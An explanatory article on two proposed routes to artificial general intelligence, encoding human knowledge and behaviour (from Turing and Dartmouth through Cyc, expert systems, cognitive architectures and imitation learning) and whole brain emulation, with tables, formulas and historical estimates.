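# Reaching artificial general intelligence by encoding human behaviour and senses, or by emulating the brain

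## The two proposals and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, from holding a conversation to learning a trade or proving a theorem. Definitions differ in how much ability they require. Two long-standing proposals for building such a machine start from humans, the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts. One would encode human behaviour and senses, and the other would emulate the brain.

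On the encoding route, people put human knowledge, behaviour and sensory input into a program, either by writing it out by hand or by letting the program learn it from data. On the emulation route, they scan a human brain and rebuild it in software part by part, expecting the copy to behave as the original did. The encoding route is about as old as the computer. The best-known roadmap for the emulation route dates from 2008.

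### The encoding proposal

The argument for encoding is that a person has a finite brain and a finite life, so whatever a person knows and can do is also finite. Somebody could describe each of these abilities, such as how to add, tie a knot or read a face, and a large enough computer could hold all the descriptions. If the computer were also connected to cameras, microphones and touch sensors, it would receive what a person receives and could do anything a person can.

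The premise about description got its most famous wording in August 1955, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire working from the conjecture that every aspect of learning and every other feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. If somebody could describe learning precisely enough, a machine could learn other things for itself, so the conjecture does not require anyone to list everything people know.

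Five years earlier, the British mathematician Alan Turing had considered both approaches. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that to make a machine mimic a person at some complex operation, one asks the person how they do it and translates the answer into a table of instructions. He thought programming a whole adult mind this way would be slow, taking sixty people fifty years at his own working speed, and proposed a "child machine" instead.

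Turing held that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets for teaching to fill, and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing likened this to evolution, except that an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause need not wait for a chance mutation to fix it.

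Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. Turing noted that if a teacher has no other channel, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the machine also needs a language for receiving instruction. He was undecided about the senses. The education of Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, suggested to him that a pupil can do without eyes so long as teacher and pupil can communicate both ways. But he also thought it worth trying to give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them.

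Later proposals also drew on the idea of a child machine. io9's *How will we build an artificial human brain?*, a popular article from about 2012, describes AI researcher Ben Goertzel's plan to program a "baby-like" intelligence and raise it in a virtual world. Goertzel defended the choice to write the algorithms directly by comparing it to building aircraft, which did not require reverse-engineering a bird.

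The encoding argument depends largely on what "describe" means, and Turing distinguished two meanings. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can follow consciously, such as stopping at a red light. He agreed that nobody could write a set of these to cover every situation. If a fault lights red and green together, a driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause another difficulty later. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, for example that a man squeaks if he is pinched. A gap in the rules of conduct is no evidence of a gap in these laws, so it may be possible to describe a person completely as a physical system but not as a list of instructions. A programmer who writes out human behaviour by hand needs the instructions, while someone who copies a brain needs only the physical laws that matter to how the brain works.

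### The emulation proposal

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford. The basic idea is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original when run on suitable hardware.

These parts are mostly neurons, or nerve cells. A neuron receives signals from other cells on its branches. When these signals push it past a threshold, it sends a spike, a brief electrical pulse, along a fibre to its synapses. Synapses are the junctions through which one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. Not every neuron works like this. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, a common laboratory animal, only a few neurons seem to spike, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*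 (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of progress since the 2008 roadmap. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, usually with the number of synapses. It does not record the signals that travel along those connections.

Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that a brain can be emulated without a theory of thought, using a database of its parts and connections and a set of local update rules. A local update rule calculates a part's next state from its present state and the signals reaching it. Applying the rules repeatedly to every part would reproduce the activity of the whole brain, even if nobody could explain that activity. For example, if the brain binds concepts together through synchronised rhythms, a correct model of the neurons would produce those rhythms even if its builders had never heard of them.

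Emulating a brain without a theory of thought would still require some understanding of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that builders must know which measurements matter, have good models of the parts, and know enough about the brain's larger-scale activity to test the result. Their argument that a computer could run the copy also depends on the claim that a computer can calculate whatever a brain does.

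The work of emulating a brain increases steeply with the brain's size. The figures below follow *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web edition of the same survey, except that the worm's neuron count is the traditional 302 instead of the survey's "about 300".

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
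| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | no figure | 0.08 mm³ |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | no figure | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

The number of neurons rises almost 500-fold from worm to fly, 500-fold from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. If the whole mouse brain had the synapse density given in the table, it would contain a little over 200 billion synapses.

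### Four meanings of "encoding"

To put human abilities "into code" can mean at least four things, and they make very different demands on the people who do it.

| What goes into the machine | Where it comes from | What the builders must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Programmers and the experts they question | How people do each task, in exact steps |
| Behaviour learned from records | Texts, recordings and logs that people leave behind | How to build a program that learns from examples |
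| Sensory streams fed to a learner | Cameras, microphones and other sensors | How to build a program that finds structure in raw input |
| A brain's structure copied into software | Scans and recordings of a brain | How each part responds to its neighbours |

An objection to one of these may not apply to the others. Turing's faulty traffic light is a problem for a programmer who writes rules, because the programmer has to foresee the fault. A program that learns from records may handle the fault sensibly without a rule for it, but it depends on what people happened to write down or film, which leaves out much of what they know. Sensory input can supply some of what the records lack, but it comes without explanations, so the learner has to work out what is worth attending to. Copying a brain is encoding only in a loose sense, and is the same as the emulation route.

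Real projects mix these methods. Turing considered building a complete system of logic into a child machine, which would have combined hand-written rules with teaching.

### Simulation and emulation

Both routes aim at a machine that behaves as people do, but they differ in whether its inner workings must match too. Researchers describe this difference with the terms "simulation" and "emulation", which are synonyms in everyday usage. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes, while an emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces those causes at some chosen level of detail.

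Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. Let *x(t)* be the state of a system at time *t* and *I* its input. A rule *f* produces the next state, and a rule *g* reads the output *O* off the present one:

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, *O(t) = g(x(t))*

A second system, with state *X* and rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within a tolerance. A simulation is also an emulation if *F* is the same rule as *f* once the states of the two systems are paired. This extra condition excludes a system whose outputs are right only because somebody adjusted the output rule *G*.

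Taken strictly, the definition would disqualify any model of a brain. Even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would still diverge from the original brain, but only into states the brain might have reached anyway.

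Zanichelli and colleagues explain the distinction with a thought experiment. A language model, a program that learns to continue text, learns the statistical patterns of one person's diary and can convincingly reproduce the author's style and opinions. When asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible one. An emulation of the author's brain would find the stored trace of the memory, or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that the model falls short because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many different brains could have written the same pages.

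A long list of inputs and outputs may not be enough to work out the mechanism that produced them. Turing put a small program on the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the answer to an untried number. Human behaviour is much more regular than those replies, or nobody could learn anything from records of it.

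The diary example is a strong objection to encoding if the goal is to recover a particular person from their writings. AGI does not require this. A machine may still be competent at chemistry even if it gives a false account of its childhood, and a model trained on millions of writers has far more evidence to learn from than one diary. However, Zanichelli and colleagues' prediction that a simulation is likely to fail in situations unlike those in its training data still applies to AGI, since coping with new situations is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. That prediction can be tested by experiment, which is necessary because definitions alone cannot settle it.

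### What counts as a minimal brain emulation

A model can reproduce some internal causes and omit others, so the word "emulation" needs a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a minimal brain emulation if it meets five conditions:

- It covers approximately all the neurons of the brain.
- An accurate connectome, mapped down to individual synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
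- It treats each neuron as a point neuron or in more detail. A point neuron is a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires, with no branching shape.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes, which is a matter of milliseconds.

The two editions of the survey define a "whole" brain differently. The longer document requires a model to include 90% of the neurons, while the web edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Faithfulness, or how closely the model's predictions match a living brain, is measured separately, so a model could meet all five conditions and still predict badly.

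The five conditions also omit plasticity and neuromodulation, both of which Zanichelli and colleagues use to rate brain models. Plasticity is the changes in synapses and wiring through which a brain learns, and neuromodulation is the slower chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits respond. A model could therefore qualify as a minimal brain emulation and be unable to learn anything, which would make it a poor candidate for AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom's own scale of success has a level closer to AGI, which they call a species-generic emulation. It must show the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn, but it need not have any particular person's memories.

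### "Possible in principle" and "soon"

The Dartmouth proposal contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One is the conjecture that a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. The other is that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems in a single summer. The summer's results could neither prove nor refute the conjecture. Turing separated the two kinds of claim more carefully. He first asked whether any imaginable computer could do well in his imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He then predicted a modest level of success in about fifty years.

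An argument that brain emulation is possible in principle does not show that it is practical, because it leaves out the time and resources required. Turing's proof that one digital computer can do the work of any other assumes enough storage and does not account for speed. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise warn that brain activity may be computable without being feasible to compute. The same argument from principle covers a worm with 302 neurons and a human being with some 280 million times as many, but it does not show how long either would take to emulate. Estimating that requires knowing how fast microscopes scan, how many mistakes software makes in tracing neurons, what memory costs and how many people are working on the problem.

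People who agree that emulation is possible give quite different dates for it. The writer at io9 accepted both routes in principle around 2012 and guessed at 50 to 75 years, possibly 100. The Allen Institute, a brain research institute in Seattle, says in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that human brain emulation is a matter of "when, not if", and likely a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues think emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade (*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, 2025).

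## Writing human knowledge and behaviour as rules

In the most literal version of the encoding approach, people write down what they know as rules that a program can apply. Researchers have tried this since the 1950s. The largest attempt, Cyc, took four decades.

### How a rule-based program works

A rule-based program has a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules, which people write in a formal language so that each statement has exactly one meaning. The inference engine finds rules whose "if" part matches the facts, adds their conclusions to the facts and repeats the process until it reaches an answer or a command to carry out.

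In an example from Turing, a machine stores two facts, that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. From these it derives the command "Do your homework now". The machine is built to carry out any command it classes as well established, so it starts the homework.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through a longer case. Douglas Lenat was the founder of Cyc, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a critic of language models. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling. The program has six rules to work with:

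1. A daughter is one of a person's children.
2. People love their children.
3. Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
4. For a human being, a first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. It makes people happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
6. People smile when something makes them happy.

In logical notation, the second rule is *∀x ∀y (person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) ⇒ loves(x, y))*, where *∀* means "for all", *∧* means "and", and *⇒* means "implies". Rules 1 and 2 imply that the person loves the daughter. Rules 3 and 4 imply that the person knows she has accomplished something significant. Rule 5 then implies that the person is happy, and rule 6 implies that the person is smiling. Cyc reaches the same conclusion by assuming that the person is not smiling and combining statements until two contradict each other, which shows that the assumption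 was wrong. The list of steps also serves as the explanation if somebody asks why.

All six rules have exceptions. The parent might be estranged from the child, or might see her walking towards a staircase. A programmer can add an "unless" for the staircase, but the stairs may have a gate, and somebody may have left it open. If ten yes-or-no circumstances can each affect the answer, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations to consider, and with twenty there are more than a million.

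Cyc's builders dealt with this by making almost every rule true only by default and letting narrower rules override broader ones. For example, one rule might be that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, and a narrower one that most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. Cyc then generates one argument that Fred, a Spaniard living in Vitoria, speaks Spanish at home and another that he speaks Basque, and selects Basque because that rule is more specific. The programmer no longer has to list every combination, but the conclusions become less certain. If each step of a hundred-step argument held 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold only about 37 times in 100.

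### Expert systems

Rule-based programs did best in narrow fields. Edward Shortliffe and others at Stanford University wrote MYCIN in the early 1970s. It used about 600 rules drawn from specialists to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. In a blind evaluation in 1979, eight outside experts rated 65% of its treatment plans acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Hospitals never used MYCIN routinely, but companies built many such programs, called expert systems, during the 1980s. The computer manufacturer DEC used one to work out which parts each customer's order needed.

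Expert systems failed badly outside their field. Lenat liked to illustrate this with a medical program that is given a description of a rusty car and diagnoses measles from its reddish spots. The program has rules about spots and diseases, but no rule that cars don't get diseases. Lenat concluded that every expert system lacked the same foundation, the everyday knowledge that people never bother to state, and that somebody would have to write it down.

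### Turing's labour estimate and the cost of Cyc

Turing estimated the labour needed to program a machine to play his imitation game well. He wrote that he would be surprised if the machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage, at least against a blind opponent (he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at two billion). He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would produce 1,000 × 60 × 365 × 50, or about 1.1 billion digits, if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

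Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and later continued it at his own company, Cycorp. His staff wrote down facts such as that a person has to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995, *CYC*). To find such knowledge, they read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader to fill something in. For example, in "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows that the head belongs to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", the reader knows that the roof belongs to the barn. The staff therefore recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then generalized each statement as far as they could, for example from horses to animals.

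A well-chosen general rule could replace a great many separate statements. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing, would take on the order of 100 million statements. The staff instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups do not overlap unless one contains the other.

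| | Turing's estimate (1950) | Cyc by 1995 | Cyc by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 | dozens | about 50 |
| Duration | 50 years | 11 years | four decades |
| Labour | 3,000 person-years | about 100 person-years | about 2,000 person-years |
| Output | about 1 billion digits | about 1 million assertions | about 30 million assertions |
| Cost | no figure | no figure | about $200 million |

The 1995 figures come from Lenat. For 2023, Lenat and Marcus give the staff and labour figures but say only that there are tens of millions of assertions. The more exact count and the cost come from Liu's *Cyc*, a critical obituary of the project published online in 2025.

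Cyc used two-thirds of the labour in Turing's estimate and probably passed his target size of a billion binary digits. Its thirty million assertions would reach that size if each took up 33 digits, or about four characters of ordinary text, and hardly any useful statement is that short. The comparison is rough, because Turing was estimating a program for one particular game and much of Cyc's text repeats the same vocabulary. Much of the work on Cyc was also discarded. Its builders replaced their first representation language because it could not express beliefs or statements about other statements. They also abandoned the numerical certainties they had attached to each assertion, because these become unmanageable when dozens of people are making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

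### What Cyc could and could not do

Cyc could build hundred-step arguments in seconds and show where each fact and rule it used came from. It could also keep conflicting bodies of knowledge separate. For example, it would name Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* but answer that there were none in the context of the real world.

Some of this was useful to customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, that was meant to find patients whose history matched a doctor's typed request and explain why it had selected each one. In another project with the clinic, researchers had statistical links between mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, for example from a mutation through a gene and a protein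 to early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implied something else that the researchers could check in the patients' records, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level.

A general method of reasoning was not enough to get these answers quickly. Cyc's engineers ended up with over 1,100 specialised reasoners, each for one type of problem, such as balancing chemical equations or working out whether Austin is in the Milky Way. They kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, but switched it off after noticing that more than a million consecutive queries to it had timed out. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

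Cyc never learned from reading, which was the purpose of the project. In 1995 Lenat described a million hand-written axioms as a critical mass that would let Cyc gather knowledge from text by itself, beginning in the mid-1990s. Twenty-eight years and about thirty million assertions later, staff still checked every axiom by hand before adding it. Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that it handles English less well than the chatbots of 2023, and that it often cannot keep up with a conversation.

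Outsiders have found it hard to judge Cyc because Cycorp published few tests. One exception was Project Halo, financed by the investment company Vulcan. Three teams, including one from Cycorp, encoded 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus and gave their systems an exam. All three systems did about as well as the median human candidate. According to Xconomy's *Vulcan’s “Digital Aristotle” Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*, entering the material cost about $10,000 a page, a rate that would bring the cost of a 700-page textbook to $7 million.

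### Soar and ACT-R

Lenat wanted Cyc to contain what people know and did not mind if it reasoned in a way no person does. Other researchers have used rules to encode how people think, including how they forget, hesitate and make mistakes, in programs called cognitive architectures. An architecture uses the same mechanisms for memory and decision-making in every task, and researchers add the knowledge each task requires.

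John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. Its working memory describes the current situation, and its long-term memory holds if-then rules. In each cycle, all the rules that match the situation act at once, proposing next steps and assigning preferences among them. A fixed procedure then chooses one step. If the preferences do not determine a choice, Soar treats the deadlock as a new problem and works on it separately. It then stores the solution as a new rule so that the same deadlock does not recur. Newell and Rosenbloom showed that this learning roughly reproduces the "power law of practice", the finding that people speed up quickly when they start practising a task and then more and more slowly. In the 1990s Laird and his colleagues used several thousand Soar rules to fly simulated aircraft in American military exercises.

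ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues also developed at Carnegie Mellon, models people more closely. It has separate modules for vision, hand movement, goals and memory for facts, and each module can pass along only one item at a time. Only one rule can act at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds. These restrictions represent the limits of human attention. If several rules match, the program tends to choose the one that has worked best in the past.

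Its memory follows an equation. Each stored fact has a base-level activation *B*, which depends on how long ago each past use of the fact took place:

*B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)*

Here *t₁* to *tₙ* are the times since each use, and *d* is a rate of decay that modellers usually set at 0.5. The fact's total activation, *A*, is the sum of *B*, a contribution from whatever the program is attending to, and some random noise. If *A* is too low, the program fails to recall the fact. Otherwise recall takes a time proportional to *e⁻ᴬ*. If a fact has been used only once and the time since that use grows fourfold, *t⁻⁰·⁵* halves, *B* falls by ln 2, and recall takes twice as long, other things being equal.

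With equations like this, ACT-R reproduces how long people take to answer questions in memory experiments and which facts they forget. It also reproduces the "fan effect": the more facts people have learned about someone, the longer they take to recognise any one of those facts. Other ACT-R models match where drivers look and how much worse they steer while dialling a phone. Anderson's group has assigned the modules to regions of the brain and used them to predict activity in brain scans.

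These models are among the most exact copies of human behaviour written by hand, but each covers a narrow task, so the driving model, for example, cannot take the memory test. A researcher also usually supplied the rules for each task and adjusted some of the numbers. Soar and ACT-R describe how a mind might use its knowledge, but do not explain how it could acquire as much knowledge as a person has.

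### Can people state what they know?

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book, he worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering along a curve whose sharpness, for a given lean, is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists do not know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

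Cyc's builders showed that people can state some of their tacit knowledge when asked. For example, anyone can say that a horse has a head, though nobody needs to be told. When Cyc was too slow at a task, its engineers showed its reasoning to human experts, asked them what shortcuts they took, and turned the answers into new reasoners. Turing's laws of behaviour also cover the cyclist's body, but interviews cannot reveal those laws. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Polanyi's objection therefore holds against using interviews to capture perception and skilled movement, but much less against using them to collect facts about horses and barns.

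The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could already match adults at draughts and some intelligence tests, yet it was hard or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years on them, and very little time on abstract reasoning. People who write rules by introspection therefore have the best access to the abilities that are easiest to program. Lenat and Marcus answer that a general AI needs only as much sense and movement as its work requires, and that much work requires little. This is a fair defence of a machine for office work, but it leaves out manual trades and doesn't explain how a symbol such as "horse" gets its meaning in a machine that has never seen one.

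### Can rules pick out what matters?

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. A program that reasons about actions in logic needs rules stating what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. For example, moving a cup changes its position but not its colour or the time of day. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, a programmer could need close to 100,000 rules just to state which properties each action doesn't change.

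Logicians have largely solved this version of the problem. In 1991 Raymond Reiter gave a method that needs only one statement for each property. Under that statement, the property holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it already held and the action did not make it false. This reduces 100,000 statements to 1,000. However, the programmer must be able to list everything that might change a property, which is realistic for a warehouse robot but much less so for everyday life.

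A wider difficulty is that a program with millions of facts must find the few relevant to the present case without examining all the others. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built much of *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) around this point. He argued that people see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and long experience of similar situations, and that no list of facts can replace this. A rule for choosing the relevant facts would need another rule saying when it applies, and so on without end. Later, he and his brother Stuart argued that people follow rules as beginners and stop doing so as they become experts, which would mean that an expert system contains the beginner's version of the expert's skill.

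Turing saw part of the problem in 1950. He wrote that there are many permitted steps at every stage of a logical argument, and that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. According to Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Lenat at first thought that searching for the right inferences was the main problem. Cyc's engineers eventually divided its knowledge into about 10,000 named contexts, so that reasoning about a car accident never has to include the blades of grass at the roadside, and wrote special reasoners for recurring problems. This worked case by case, which supports Dreyfus to some extent, because the engineers supplied the sense of relevance each time. They switched off the theorem prover, the one reasoner meant to work without that help.

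Dreyfus was wrong, though, if he meant that a machine must work the way an expert does to match one. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. In chess the rules determine what can be relevant, and a fast enough search can make up for poor judgement.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, drew a broader conclusion from cases like Deep Blue. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had each tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but methods that used more computing power for search and learning eventually did far better, because computing kept getting cheaper.

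Cyc's figures fit this account. Its staff averaged about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 over the whole project, with most of the improvement coming late. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015, perhaps because much of the later material was business rules that customers had already written down. That sevenfold saving is small compared with the fall in the price of a calculation, which was many thousandfold over the life of the project. Cycorp could not make up the difference by hiring, because it found that larger teams generally produced less in total.

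The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days, arguing that AI still depended on human ingenuity, but in different parts of the work. People designed the image-recognition networks, built in the assumption that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture, and labelled the training images. This is a good reason not to read the essay as a claim that design no longer matters, but it does not justify writing down knowledge one statement at a time.

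Lenat took the opposite view. He called automatic learning a "free-lunch" tactic, arguing that a program can learn only at the edge of what it already knows. One of his tests was the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Replacing "feared" with "advocated" changes who "they" refers to, and he wrote in 1995 that statistics could not resolve such questions. He was wrong about this. Language models, which learn from text without hand-written rules, now resolve such sentences about as well as people do. Marcus himself co-wrote a 2022 paper, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, about a test made up of sentences like this one.

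### Combining rules with learned models

Lenat and Marcus responded to the success of language models by proposing to combine them with Cyc. A language model is fluent and covers almost every subject, but it may produce falsehoods that sound confident, and it cannot reliably trace a claim to its source. Cyc could check the model's statements and supply the reasoning behind them. It could also generate millions of common-sense statements to train the model on, including ones too obvious for anybody to publish, such as that people believe cats can breathe. The model could translate English into Cyc's formal language, removing the obstacle that had kept Cyc from taking in written text.

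Lenat and Marcus tried the translation with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, on a question that asked whether the listener had touched a blue object in Paris on a particular date. The result looked right at first glance, but it had the date touching the object and left out "you". They hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts more easily than it could translate the English on its own, but they reported no working system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) uses their list of requirements but argues against relying on Cyc, because it is complex and proprietary. The paper instead proposes a reasoner that works back from the question to the rules that could answer it.

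The most advanced combinations of learning and explicit rules use the rules of logic and computing rather than descriptions of human behaviour. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in November 2025, a learned network suggests steps in a mathematical proof and a program called Lean checks each step against the rules of logic. Together with a geometry system, it reached the silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although people first had to translate the problems into Lean's language. In the same company's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models write and revise computer programs, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version. One of these programs found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when the standard fast method of 1969 is applied twice.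 Chatbots also write and run short programs to do arithmetic or sort a table.

These systems reverse Lenat's plan, in which people would write down common sense first so that learning could start from it. Whatever common sense these systems have comes from learning, and explicit rules handle what can be checked exactly. AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve show that this works for mathematics and programming. They are much weaker evidence that a logical reasoner could check a model's claims about horses, marriages or car accidents, where almost every rule has exceptions.

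### Scale, method or principle

Lack of scale is a weak explanation for Cyc's failure. Cyc grew to about thirty times the size at which the project had expected it to start learning independently, using labour of the same order of magnitude as Turing had imagined. 300 million assertions might still have succeeded where 30 million did not. By Liu's count, Cyc was doubling about every six years, and at that pace it would have needed about twenty more years to reach 300 million. But its staff were still checking each assertion by hand, and there is no published evidence that Cyc had begun to learn by itself.

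More evidence counts against the method of writing rules by hand. Even as the cost of each assertion fell, a person still had to check it, and hand-written rules best capture what people can put into words. A program built this way also cannot correct itself when a rule doesn't match the world, so a person has to notice the error and write the exception. Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse by keeping outside researchers from finding faults or building on what worked, but it can hardly explain why Cyc did not learn to read even within the company.

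Whether hand-written rules fail in principle depends on what they are meant to contain. Polanyi's bicycle and Lenat and Marcus's can opener are strong evidence against the claim that people could state everything they know. They do not refute the Dartmouth conjecture, because the precise description it requires need not come from introspection. A program can extract it from examples of what people have written and done.

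## Learning human behaviour from records of it

Imitation learning trains a program to produce what a person would say or do in the same situation. Unlike Cyc, whose staff had to put each piece of knowledge into words, an imitation learner works from examples, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has stated. The language models behind today's chatbots are first trained this way.

### The data, the objective and the result

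Each data point pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that a person took in it. In chess, the situation is a position and the action is a move. In text, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A page of text yields hundreds of pairs, and nobody has to label them.

The learner is usually a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable parameters, *θ*. For any situation, it gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the parameters to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

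*L(θ) = −(1/N) × [ln p(a₁ | s₁) + ln p(a₂ | s₂) + … + ln p(a_N | s_N)]*

Here *N* is the number of pairs, and *p(a | s)* is the probability that the network with parameters *θ* gives to action *a* in situation *s*. If a person wrote "mat" and the network had given "mat" a probability of 0.9, that pair adds 0.11 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6.

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If 70% of players in some chess position take a pawn and 30% castle, a network with the lowest possible loss also takes the pawn 70% of the time, whichever move is better. It copies mistakes as readily as good moves, unless the situation includes a clue about who is acting, such as the players' ratings.

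Language models have billions to trillions of parameters, according to *Language models and psychological sciences*, and this lets them learn much more than which words tend to occur together. For example, a model that can add is better at predicting the last line of a worked sum. The training objective rewards any ability that makes human text easier to predict, even one like arithmetic that isn't explicitly part of the objective.

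### How small errors compound

A program that imitates people well one step at a time can still fail at a long task. Its training data contains only situations that people encountered. When the program acts alone, a small error can put it in a situation outside that data, where it is more likely to make another error, as *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, then at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated in 2010 how much errors can compound when a program imitates an expert. If the program errs with probability *ε* per step in the situations the expert visits, its total loss over a task of *H* steps can be of the order of *εH²*. If errors did not lead to further errors, the loss would be only *εH*.

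Suppose a program copies a clerk and goes wrong once in a thousand steps. The table gives the average number of wrong steps if the program recovers immediately and if it never recovers.

| Steps in the task | Chance of no error | Wrong steps with immediate recovery | Wrong steps with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 | 368 |

If a program cannot recover from a mistake, lengthening the task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of wrong steps by about 90, close to the hundredfold increase that *H²* implies. The growth slows for longer tasks only because the number of wrong steps cannot exceed the total number of steps.

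A better training method can't always avoid this. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can do better than *H²* growth, even if it can ask the expert for advice while it acts. The proof uses tasks constructed so that the imitator can't recover from a mistake. Many real tasks allow recovery. A writer can correct a misspelled word and a programmer can fix code that crashes, and an imitator learns to do the same from records of people making such corrections.

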